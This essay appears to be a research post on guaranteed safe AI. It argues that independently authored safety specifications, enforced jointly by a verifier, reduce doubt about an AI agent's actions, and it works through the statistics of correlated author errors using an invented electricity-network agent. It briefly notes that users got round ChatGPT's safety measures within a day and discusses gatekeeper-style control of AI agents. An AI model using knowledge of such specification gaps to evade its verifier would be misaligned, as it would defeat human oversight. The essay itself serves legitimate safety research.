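# Independent specification authors as an assurance argument for guaranteed safe AI

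## Why a guarantee about an AI system depends on who wrote its specification

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can reveal unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous systems to show that the risk is below a stated level, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already must.

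The guarantee has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier takes both and produces either a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box, since the proof may concern only its outputs.

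In an invented example, an AI agent proposes switching actions on a regional electricity network, opening and closing the breakers that connect each line to the rest. The world model predicts the resulting voltages and currents. The specification requires every voltage to stay within its limits and every line to carry no more than its rated current, and the verifier allows only actions that it can prove meet both requirements. Engineers have isolated one line, and a maintenance crew is working on it. When a neighbouring line approaches its rated current, the agent proposes closing the breakers on the isolated line so that the two can share the load. This would keep voltages within their limits and prevent an overload, so the verifier correctly proves that the action meets the specification. But the action would also put the crew in contact with a live conductor, which the specification doesn't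 rule out because nobody included maintenance crews in it.

Real networks use permits and physical locks to prevent this. But the verifier's approval counts as evidence of safety only if the specification also includes the rule those permits embody. Omitting the rule is an authoring error, which is any difference between what a specification says and what people intended, including a missing case. Without the rule, the network's specification is not adequate, meaning that satisfying it does not imply the safety that people intended.

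### What the definition asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle. The verifier must supply a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound or something comparable. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification.

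Under that last condition, if the network's specification mentions only voltages and currents, a crew's position is not relevant to it, and a world model with no people in it still complies. The world model can therefore repeat an omission by the specification's author that a reviewer might otherwise have caught there.

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller leave some uncertainty unquantified. A specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For the network, ψ might be the probability that all voltages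 and currents stay within limits over the next hour. An agent could score 1 on that measure and still energise the crew's line. The definition has no term for what people meant, so any argument that ψ is adequate has to come from outside the mathematics.

The main definition covers a "single, set of, or distribution of" specifications, though the version in symbols has only one, ψ. The paper's reason for including sets and distributions is that adequate specifications are hard to formulate, so it may be desirable to use several, or a distribution over them produced by a learning process. The paper does not prescribe who should write the specifications in a set, whether those people may talk to one another, or what to do when the specifications conflict. Specifications from several teams would fit the definition, and so would several drafts by one person.

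### Where people enter

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would give if carried out successfully.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Part the paper gives to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | Judgements of the system's safety | A pool of people judges by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | Not stated |
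| 3 | Formal statements of limited properties that are fairly easy to express | People write them by hand |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Not stated |
| 5 | A specification composed of parts that AI synthesises | People audit every part |
| 6 | Formal statements of comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort to express | People write them by hand |
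| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Not stated |

Humans write the specifications at Levels 3 and 6 and audit machine-written ones at Level 5. The scale ranks the approaches "if successfully carried out", not by how likely they are to succeed. A Level 3 specification of voltage limits could describe voltage flawlessly and still be inadequate for safety. A Level 6 specification would aim to include the crews, along with much else, and every added clause gives its authors another chance to make a mistake. Auditing at Level 5 is still difficult because the auditor has to notice missing clauses as well as check the ones present.

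Engineers routinely write formal specifications in some fields. The paper's examples include collision avoidance in robotics, controllers that must keep a machine inside a safe region, and software for medical devices. Specifications are harder to write for open-ended settings. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone must first define harm, and that definition would need a very detailed world model, since the same advice may help one person and injure another. Measurable proxies for harm exist, but they may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against them.

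*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "guaranteed safety by design" as designing systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification. It lists three lines of research toward this goal, all of which take the specification as given: turning learned algorithms into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts.

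### How much doubt a successful proof leaves

Industries that must justify dangerous equipment do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are a type of assurance case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the purpose of assurance cases as providing justifiable confidence in a claim about some critical property. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) argues that proper risk assessment requires expressing that confidence as a number.

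In the assurance arguments described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a main claim rests on subclaims, which ultimately rest on evidence. A step in the argument may also have a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound, such as that a model is faithful or that two pieces of work are independent. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

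The result that matters most for GS AI is more than twenty years old and concerns protection software of the kind nuclear plants use. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider an argument that rests on formal proof. Let G be the claim that the software contains no faults, E the event that the mathematical verification succeeds, and A the assumption that the formal specification correctly captures the engineers' informal requirements. Then:

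P(not G | E) = P(not G | E, A) · P(A) + P(not G | E, not A) · P(not A)

The first term is zero, because a program that provably meets a correct specification has no faults. For the second they assume the worst, that the claim is false whenever the assumption is. What remains is:

P(not G | E) ≤ P(not A)

After a successful proof, doubt about the claim is no greater than doubt about the specification. An assessor who is 95% confident that the specification is adequate may be 95% confident in the result, but this method does not justify greater confidence.

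Their paper also works through a testing argument, which behaves differently. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, provided the tests represent real use. If the assessor has 1% doubt that they do, total doubt roughly doubles, to about 2%. More tests would reduce the statistical doubt but not the doubt about whether the tests are representative. A completed proof has no statistical doubt, so better proof tools can't reduce the doubt that remains, though they may let engineers verify larger systems or verify them sooner.

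Strictly, the weights in the derivation should be probabilities given that the proof succeeded, but the formula uses plain P(A). The two are equal if success carries no information about whether the specification is adequate. It may carry some, because a specification with missing clauses is easier to satisfy than a complete one, and everything satisfies an empty specification. An unexpectedly easy proof could therefore be a reason to look at the specification again.

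Bloomfield and Littlewood had conventional software in mind, so applying the bound to AI is an inference. It also requires two more sources of doubt, because the world model may be wrong and so may the program that checks the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule that doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims it needs, even when those doubts are correlated. They no longer recommend the rule for general use because it gives very low confidence over a long argument, but a single step with three sources of doubt avoids this problem. If, for illustration, doubt is 5% in the network specification, 1% in the world model and 0.1% in the checker, total doubt is at most 6.1%. A perfect checker would reduce that bound to 6.0%, while halving the doubt in the specification would reduce it to 3.6%.

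Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They give no similar bound for a mistaken specification.

### Proof gets cheaper and the specification does not

Until recently, proofs took so much work that this problem was hard to see. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a cybersecurity call for proposals from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. It also cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. The benchmark supplied the specification for every task, and off-the-shelf language models, given nothing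 else, produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical effort in the GS AI family described here, and it has changed course since it began under David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper. At that time, ARIA described a plan to build world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents and provide the kind of quantitative guarantee people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

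In November 2025 ARIA dropped the strand that would have paid a dedicated team to develop machine learning for this workflow. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. His successor as director, Nora Ammann, reports in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient instead.

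She also writes in her thesis that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit with care. The programme therefore wants tools that help people write specifications with AI, draw out knowledge that is tacit or spread across several parties, and reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. A tool that reveals hidden assumptions might well have prompted the network's engineers to consider maintenance. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to prospective applicants published in SoTA Letters, Ammann adds that getting specifications right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

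The programme has changed again since the thesis. ARIA's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with a combined £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA has cancelled a planned second call for applications that control physical systems. The thesis still lists electricity networks as a possible domain, but teams are now writing specifications mostly for software and hardware components, where a specification has less to leave out.

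### Independence in the current proposals

None of these documents bases its guarantee on author redundancy, in which two or more teams separately write the same specification and all the results are used. The 2024 paper comes close to the idea twice. It suggests that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, which would help a developer who already had two. In a passage on fault trees, it also notes that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n². Its examples are a vehicle's different sensors and an ensemble of models that screens for malicious inputs. It does not apply the calculation to the people who write specifications.

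ARIA's cybersecurity call does require independence, but between the builders and a red team that attacks their work. ARIA acknowledges that "the specification itself may be incomplete" and uses the red team to address this. Teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and a week of review follows. No organisation may serve on both sides. Applicants must explain how they will validate their specifications, and they must publish them so that outsiders can inspect the claims.

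A red team assigned to the electricity network might think of the maintenance crew, and so do part of a second author's work. But it watches the builders throughout, so it partly sees the problem as they do, and it delivers a report on the attacks it tried. A second author would deliver another specification, which the verifier could enforce alongside the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood's paper already contains a bound for two such proofs, which depends on the probability that both specifications are wrong.

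## The case for counting independent authorship as evidence

Suppose the operator of the invented electricity network hires two teams, one in Leeds and one in Bristol, gives them the same brief, and forbids them to talk to each other. Both write formulas requiring voltages and currents to stay within their limits. The Leeds team specifies nothing else. One of the Bristol engineers used to repair lines, so the Bristol team also specifies that no breaker may close onto a line while a crew holds a permit to work on it.

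The operator can use the two texts in three ways. It can compare them to find mistakes. It can use joint enforcement, in which the verifier refuses any action that fails either text. If the two texts mean the same thing, it can also cite their agreement in its safety case as evidence that both are right. These uses guard against different mistakes, and the argument for a numerical reduction in doubt is strongest for joint enforcement.

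### Comparing drafts to find errors

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can look for a situation that one specification allows and the other forbids. Here it would find the case where a breaker closes onto the crew's line. Nobody has to think of that case beforehand, though someone still has to decide which team is right. Without the Bristol text, the omission would probably stay hidden, because a proof of a property narrower than the one people asked for "passes every check" (Amster 2026, *claimcheck*).

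Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tried such a comparison on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement into logic several times, and a solver compared the translations. For 12 of the requirements, the translations differed in meaning. In one example, the requirement gives a temperature range for the dialysis fluid, and the translations differ on whether the range includes its end points. The solver returned the temperatures where they differ, 33°C and 40°C. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until the translations matched. Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for separate teams, so the experiment is better evidence about ambiguous wording than about rules that an author forgets.

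Comparing the drafts can't reveal an error that both contain in the same form. If the Bristol team had forgotten the crew too, the solver would have found no discrepancy.

If the teams merge their drafts after seeing the differences, the operator can no longer treat them as two separate chances of getting the specification right. The merged text, which both teams sign after Leeds accepts the crew rule, is probably better than either draft. But a proof against it rests on the single assumption that this text is adequate, and both teams have accepted any mistake left in it. Merging could also add a mistake. If the Leeds engineers had persuaded their colleagues that physical locks already protect crews, the merged text would have left out the crew rule.

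Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same effect in assurance arguments generally. When one subclaim removes only concerns that another has already removed, it adds nothing, and confidence in the parent claim is just the higher of the confidences in the two subclaims. Two signed copies of a merged specification are an extreme case. An operator who wants the benefit of joint enforcement should therefore leave the original drafts in force. The Leeds draft doesn't need the crew rule, since the Bristol draft already blocks the action. Comparing the drafts still helps find rules that are too strict, which joint enforcement can't fix.

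### Why two specifications can leave less doubt than one

With both drafts in force, the agent again proposes closing the breakers on the isolated line. The verifier proves that the action meets the Leeds specification, which contains a potentially fatal mistake, but finds that it violates the Bristol one. It therefore rejects the action, and nobody is hurt.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) call a formula sufficient if its author's intent admits everything the formula admits. A sufficient formula is safe to enforce even if it is stricter than necessary. Adding a requirement never admits anything new, so if either of two specifications is sufficient, the two combined are also sufficient. An adequate specification is sufficient in this sense with respect to safety.

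Bloomfield and Littlewood turn this into a bound on doubt. Let A₁ be the assumption that the Leeds specification is adequate and A₂ the same assumption about the Bristol one. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the two proofs succeed, and G the claim that the system is safe. There are four possibilities:

P(not G | E₁, E₂) = P(not G | E₁, E₂, A₁, A₂) · P(A₁, A₂)  
+ P(not G | E₁, E₂, A₁, not A₂) · P(A₁, not A₂)  
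+ P(not G | E₁, E₂, not A₁, A₂) · P(not A₁, A₂)  
+ P(not G | E₁, E₂, not A₁, not A₂) · P(not A₁, not A₂)

The first three terms are zero, because a system that provably meets an adequate specification is safe, whatever is wrong with the other one. For the last term they assume the worst, that the system is unsafe whenever both assumptions are false. This leaves:

P(not G | E₁, E₂) ≤ P(not A₁, not A₂)

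The right-hand side is the joint doubt, the probability that every team's specification is inadequate. (The caveat about using plain P(A) in the bound for one specification applies here too.)

Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt in each of two specifications. If the two are independent, the joint doubt is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the teams always fail together, the joint doubt is 10%, and the operator has paid for a second specification that adds no assurance. Real teams fall between those figures, depending on how their errors are related, which the formula does not specify.

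This is a larger benefit than a second argument usually brings. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a single testing argument with 10% statistical doubt and 10% doubt about its assumptions supports 81% confidence. Adding a second testing argument with independent assumptions raises that to only 89.1% on their cautious calculation, because the statistical doubt remains. A second proof raises confidence from 90% to 99%, and combining a proof with a testing argument gives 98.1%, both assuming independence.

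In the earlier illustration for the network, halving the 5% doubt in the specification reduced total doubt from at most 6.1% to at most 3.6%. Adding a second specification, equally good and fully independent, would reduce the joint doubt in the specifications to 0.25% and total doubt to at most 1.35%. Most of the remaining doubt would come from the world model, which both proofs share.

The bound is also pessimistic, which strengthens the case for giving credit to independent authorship. Suppose the Leeds team forgot crews, while the Bristol team forgot that a transformer overheats if it runs near its limit for hours. The formula counts this as a failure because neither specification is adequate alone. But the two can be adequate together, because the Bristol specification protects the crew and the Leeds specification protects the transformer. Harm gets through only where both teams are wrong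 about the same situation, which is a coincident error.

### How much of this argument is published

Bloomfield and Littlewood list four forms that two-legged arguments have taken in practice. In one, both legs use exactly the same evidence but "different, non-communicating teams of human expert analysts". They point out that this is the only form in which both legs start from the same evidence and end in the same claim. They don't apply the bound for two proofs to it. Combining this form with the bound, so that each team's judgement becomes a specification with its own proof, is a short inference.

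They also warn against the 1% figure. A "naïve claim of independence" seems unreasonable to them, because discovering that one assumption is false suggests that people do not understand the domain well, which should lower confidence in the other assumption too. They cite research showing that physicists measuring physical constants kept overstating their accuracy for more than a century, despite repeating and reviewing one another's work.

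Overlap can also be total. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, a 2026 case study, describes a satellite catalogue in which two checking paths imported the same table of constants, so no input could have made them disagree about a satellite's status code.

In theory, joint doubt could also be lower than 1% if the developer chose a second team because it was strong where the first was weak. Hiring someone who has repaired lines is a modest attempt at this. Bloomfield and Littlewood allow for the possibility but note that engineers are generally, and rightly, suspicious of such claims about software.

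Dalrymple and colleagues present several parts of this argument but do not combine them. Their rule for redundant components gives the same 1% for two components that each fail one time in ten, provided the failures can be shown to be independent. They also suggest that AI could propose new specifications, criticise existing ones, and generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. The last of these applies to comparing drafts.

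Their definition leaves open how to combine the results from a set or distribution of specifications, and the method can determine whether an action passes. Suppose closing the breaker scores 1, the maximum, on the Leeds specification and 0 on the Bristol one. Joint enforcement requires both scores to be acceptable, so the verifier rejects the action. Averaging over a distribution gives 0.5. If 99 out of 100 specifications omitted the crew, the average would be 0.99, and the action might pass. The bound on joint doubt applies only if failing any one specification blocks the action.

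A majority vote loses the bound in the same way. If two of three teams forgot the crew, the vote would energise the crew's line. Acar and Goldweber tested a form of voting on security rules for Amazon's cloud. They grouped equivalent formulas written by language models and took the largest group. Experts judged 20 cases and found the winning formula unsafe to enforce in 5 of them.

### Agreement as evidence

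Suppose the solver finds no difference between the two specifications. Enforcing both is then the same as enforcing one, but their agreement gives the operator some evidence that they are correct. There are many ways to write a wrong specification, and two teams that made mistakes independently would seldom write equivalent ones.

Suppose, generously, that each team has a 10% chance of error, the errors are independent, and any two correct texts match. Both texts are then correct 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. If one in ten of the wrong pairs happens to match, those pairs make up 0.1% of all cases. The chance that two matching texts are wrong is therefore 0.1 divided by 81.1, or about 0.12%, much lower than the 1% from joint enforcement.

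The weak assumption is that wrong specifications rarely match. Two teams that miscalculate a limit will probably get different numbers, but two teams that both forget the crew and get everything else right will write equivalent specifications. If every wrong pair matches, the probability that matching specifications are wrong is 1/82, or about 1.2%, and agreement adds no extra benefit. Joint enforcement requires the teams to fail in different situations. Counting agreement as evidence also requires their errors to differ when they fail in the same situation.

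Experiments with language models support giving independent authorship moderate credit. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model write each specification in two artificial notations designed to prevent it from simply copying the structure of one version into the other. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved that the two versions matched. They counted it as correct if it admitted all the reference outputs and caught every buggy program in their tests. On one set of programming tasks, 18% of the specifications that GPT-5.4 mini wrote directly were correct, compared with 44% of those accepted after a match. Agreement was therefore evidence of correctness, though more than half of the matching specifications were still wrong.

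Amazon sells a service that uses agreement in this way. It compares a chatbot's statements with a company's policies, which it stores as logical rules. Three language models translate each statement into logic, and by default the service approves the statement only if all three translations agree. An, Bayless and colleagues report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that this rule cut wrongful approvals on a benchmark from 27 to 10. It also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. All three translations are checked against the same stored policy, so an error in the policy can go undetected even when they agree.

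A match between two formal texts is also much weaker evidence when one was derived from the other. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formal text back into English, formalise the English again and check that the two formal versions match. This can expose a faulty translation, but if the first version omits the crew, the English and the second version will probably omit it too.

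### What joint enforcement costs

Every specification blocks some acceptable actions, and these refusals add up when several specifications are enforced together. If each of five specifications independently blocks 2% of acceptable actions, 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, of those actions pass all five, and the other 9.6% are wrongly refused. If all five blocked the same actions, only 2% would be wrongly refused. The differences between teams that reduce joint doubt therefore tend to increase refusals.

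Acar and Goldweber's example of a payment service shows how this happens. The intent is that every request be authenticated. One candidate formula requires certificates from both sides and a signed token. Another requires the certificates and an internet address on an approved list. The service runs on an open network, where no list can include every legitimate customer, so enforcing both formulas turns some of them away. Their own method looks for the least strict formula that is still sufficient, and it produced no unsafe choice in the 20 cases. But it relies on a language model to judge sufficiency, which brings back the doubt that joint enforcement was meant to reduce.

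A refusal can also do harm. When the verifier blocks the agent's action on the network, the neighbouring line is still close to its rated current, and someone has to disconnect customers or find another route for the power. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off in traffic, and they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The derivation of the bound depends on such a backup, because an adequate specification ensures only that the actions it passes are safe, not that refusing an action is safe. Without a backup, a needlessly strict rule from one team can cause the accident that the other team's specification would have prevented.

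In some situations the two specifications may leave no permitted action. For example, the Leeds text might forbid disconnecting a hospital when the only other way to supply it is through the line on which the crew is working. Such conflicts are hard to find by eye. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, 51% of participants said that inconsistent formal specifications were hard to identify. Hall and Eiers used a solver to check that their 64 requirements could all hold at once. If they couldn't, the solver would have identified a conflicting group. The network needs a stronger check, because there must be a permitted action in every state the network can reach.

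One remedy is to rank the rules so that the less important one gives way. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a ranked "rulebook" for self-driving cars. But whenever a rule from one specification gives way, the system no longer satisfies both specifications, and in that situation the operator again relies on one team.

A second team also adds to the cost. Programmers once tried writing several versions of whole programs for reliability, and *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on chip design software, attributes the decline of that practice largely to its doubled cost. AI that can rewrite tens of thousands of lines of code in weeks makes duplication far more affordable, but the saving is worthwhile only if AI authors don't repeat one another's mistakes.

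### When neither team is mistaken

Some disagreements between specifications don't come from errors. Dai and colleagues found one in a task that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The task doesn't say what to do if the word is empty. In one of their notations, 8 of the model's 10 specifications gave one answer, while all 10 in the other notation gave the opposite answer. Only the person who set the task could say which answer was intended.

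The Leeds team might let a line on the network run above its rated current for half an hour to keep a hospital supplied, while the Bristol team never allows it. Both teams understand the equipment, but they weigh a small risk to the line against the patients' needs differently. A solver can find this difference but can't determine which rule is better. Enforcing both specifications together always applies the stricter rule, even though nobody has decided that it is better.

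Such disagreements also make the 10% figures hard to interpret. Adequacy depends on what people intended, and where they intend different things, the assessor has no single fact to be uncertain about. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute what counts as harm in borderline cases, and would ideally leave such questions to collective deliberation. For the network, the hospital question would have to be settled before either team starts work, and the answer put in the brief. Both teams would then depend on the brief being right.

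## The case for counting it at a discount

The same sentence in a shared brief can mislead both teams, and some situations are hard for anyone to foresee. Bev Littlewood, Robin Bloomfield, John Rushby and their colleagues, who have spent decades on the reliability of safety-critical software, accept that a second team usually helps. They object to multiplying the two teams' chances of error as if the errors were unrelated. They want assessors to state how strongly the errors might be related and to reduce the claimed benefit to match.

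Most of their work concerns protection systems with two separately built channels, each able to bring a plant to a safe state. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails in a randomly chosen situation where it is needed. Joint enforcement has the same structure, because either specification can block a harmful action. But a channel's probability of failure is a rate that engineers can estimate by testing, whereas doubt about a specification is an assessor's degree of belief about a single text. Some of the formulas below hold for both, and others need an extra assumption.

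### Why separate authors err together

In experiments in the 1980s, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen even without contact between the programmers. They imagine a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same requirements. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programmers whose programs give a wrong output. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

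For the electricity network, let x be a situation in which the agent proposes a harmful action, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's specification allows it. If the operator picks two teams independently, both err in situation x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the situations that arise in use gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so:

P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

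The first term is the figure for independent errors. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same in practically every situation. So unless all situations are equally difficult, two teams will err together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if they never communicate.

Suppose 99% of situations are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Then:

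- one team errs with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%
- two teams err together with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 0.25%
- independence would give 0.00599², or about 0.0036%

The true chance that both teams err is about 70 times the figure calculated by assuming their errors are independent. If the Leeds team has erred, the situation is probably a hard one, so the chance that the Bristol team has erred too is about 42%. The second team is still worth having, since it cuts the rate of harmful approvals by more than half.

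A third team under joint enforcement would halve the rate again, to about 0.125%. Under a majority vote, the arrangement Eckhardt and Lee analysed, three teams would approve a harmful action in half of the hard situations, giving a rate of 0.5%. This is twice the rate for two teams whose specifications the verifier enforces together.

These are averages over all the pairs of teams an operator might have hired, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ and explored the effect of different assumptions about it. Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, later measured θ on more than six thousand programs.

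### Authors who work differently

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a situation that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives their result in this form:

P(both err) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the two teams' average error rates. The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, both teams err together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

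If each team in the example above still found 1% of situations hard, but never the same ones, each team's error rate would stay at 0.6% and the joint rate would fall to 0.0011%, about a third of the independent figure. If half of each team's hard situations were also hard for the other, the joint rate would be 0.126%, 35 times the independent figure, so most of the possible benefit disappears well before the overlap is complete.

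This is the theoretical basis for hiring someone who has repaired lines, or for having one team write rules about equipment while the other starts from accident reports. But Rushby notes that the covariance is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider it debatable whether anyone can make methods different enough for the covariance to be negative. Even if someone did, they think it unlikely that an assessor could be certain of it for a particular pair.

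### From situations to briefs

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns how often two specifications fail in the same situation. Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound on joint doubt instead requires the probability that both specifications are inadequate. A single situation that arises once in ten years can make a specification inadequate.

The same algebra applies if the difficulty comes from the brief. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team would write an inadequate specification from this brief. The assessor doesn't know θ, but suppose there is a 90% chance that the brief is clear and θ is 5%, and a 10% chance that it is misleading and θ is 55%. Doubt in each specification is then 10%, and the joint doubt is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, compared with 1% if the specifications were independent.

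Eckhardt and Lee do not make this substitution, and the figures are invented, but the example quantifies Bloomfield and Littlewood's warning that one false assumption should lower confidence in the other. An assessor who learned that the Leeds specification was inadequate would raise their doubt about the Bristol one from 10% to 32.5%, because the brief would then seem more likely to be misleading.

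### Doubt about independence as a number

Few assessors could write down a difficulty function, but Littlewood and Povyakalo's approach requires much less of them. The work grew out of conversations with engineers licensing a two-channel protection system that had to fail on no more than one demand in a million. The engineers claimed a probability of failure of 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, then multiplied them to reach 10⁻⁶. They accepted that the channels might be modestly dependent, but believed both figures were pessimistic enough to compensate.

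Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this offsets pessimism about each channel with optimism about the pair, without measuring either. They also found engineers and regulators willing to say things like "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent". Dependence ranges from channels that never fail together to channels that always do. Exact independence is a single point in that range, so it makes little sense to assign it a 90% probability.

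They therefore ask about a range. Two channels are "not worse than independent" if they fail together no more often than pA·pB. Let d be the assessor's doubt about this, and let A be the better channel, so that pA ≤ pB. If the condition holds, the joint rate is at most pA·pB. If it doesn't, the joint rate could be as high as pA but no higher, because the pair cannot fail more often than its better member. Weighting the two cases gives:

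P(both fail) ≤ pA·pB·(1 − d) + pA·d

With the engineers' figures and 10% doubt about independence, this gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the target. Taken at face value, their figures meet the target only if the doubt, d, is exactly zero. Their pessimism can help only if they state how large it is. If the better channel's rate is actually no worse than 10⁻⁵, the claim of 10⁻⁶ holds with 5% doubt. With 10% doubt it narrowly fails, and the engineers would need to see 10,642 failure-free demands to restore it.

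The second term usually dominates. With two channels at 10⁻³ each and 10% doubt about their independence, the bound is about 10⁻⁴, which is ten times better than one channel but a hundred times worse than independence would give. If the pair then handles 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound drops to 2.06 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt drops to 3.65%. A pair that always failed together would fail about once in a thousand demands, so it would probably have failed during the test. The bound doesn't fall further because a milder dependence, with a joint failure rate of about one in two thousand, could easily have gone unnoticed.

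Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator can use the claimed figure and the number of tests to calculate the largest doubt at which the claim would still hold, then ask whether the evidence justifies a doubt that small. For two channels at 10⁻⁴ each and 100,000 tests without failure, a claim of 10⁻⁶ holds with up to 23% doubt.

For two specifications with 10% doubt about each and 10% doubt about their independence, the same formula gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.9%. Applying it here requires an extra assumption, because two finished specifications, unlike two channels, have no joint failure rate. Each is either adequate or inadequate. The formula makes sense if the assessor asks how often teams hired and briefed in this way would both write inadequate specifications.

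The benefit from testing carries over less well, because Littlewood and Povyakalo assume that the demands represent real use. If the people who wrote the simulated situations also forgot about maintenance crews, 2,000 clean runs are no evidence about crews.

### When the claim of independence is itself in doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's technical report of December 2025 deals directly with confidence in claims, so it is easier to apply here. It replaces their older rule of adding up doubts. They now call each scenario in which a claim would be false a "concern" and measure an argument by the probability of the concerns it eliminates.

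Their example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Such code is dangerous because a fault can make it run. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of their separate doubts, 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

The product rule applies only where either argument would be enough by itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, includes a claim that developers would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They would have to detect the attack, revise the safety case, then remove the system, and confidence in those steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Because every step has to succeed, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidences rather than the doubts and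 get about 22%. In a guarantee for the network, either specification may be enough, but the world model and the proof checker both have to be right.

If an assessor knows nothing about how two arguments are related, the Fréchet bounds still apply. These are the limits on the probability of a combination of events when only the separate probabilities are known. Combined confidence is the sum of the two confidences minus their overlap:

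confidence = cA + cB − overlap

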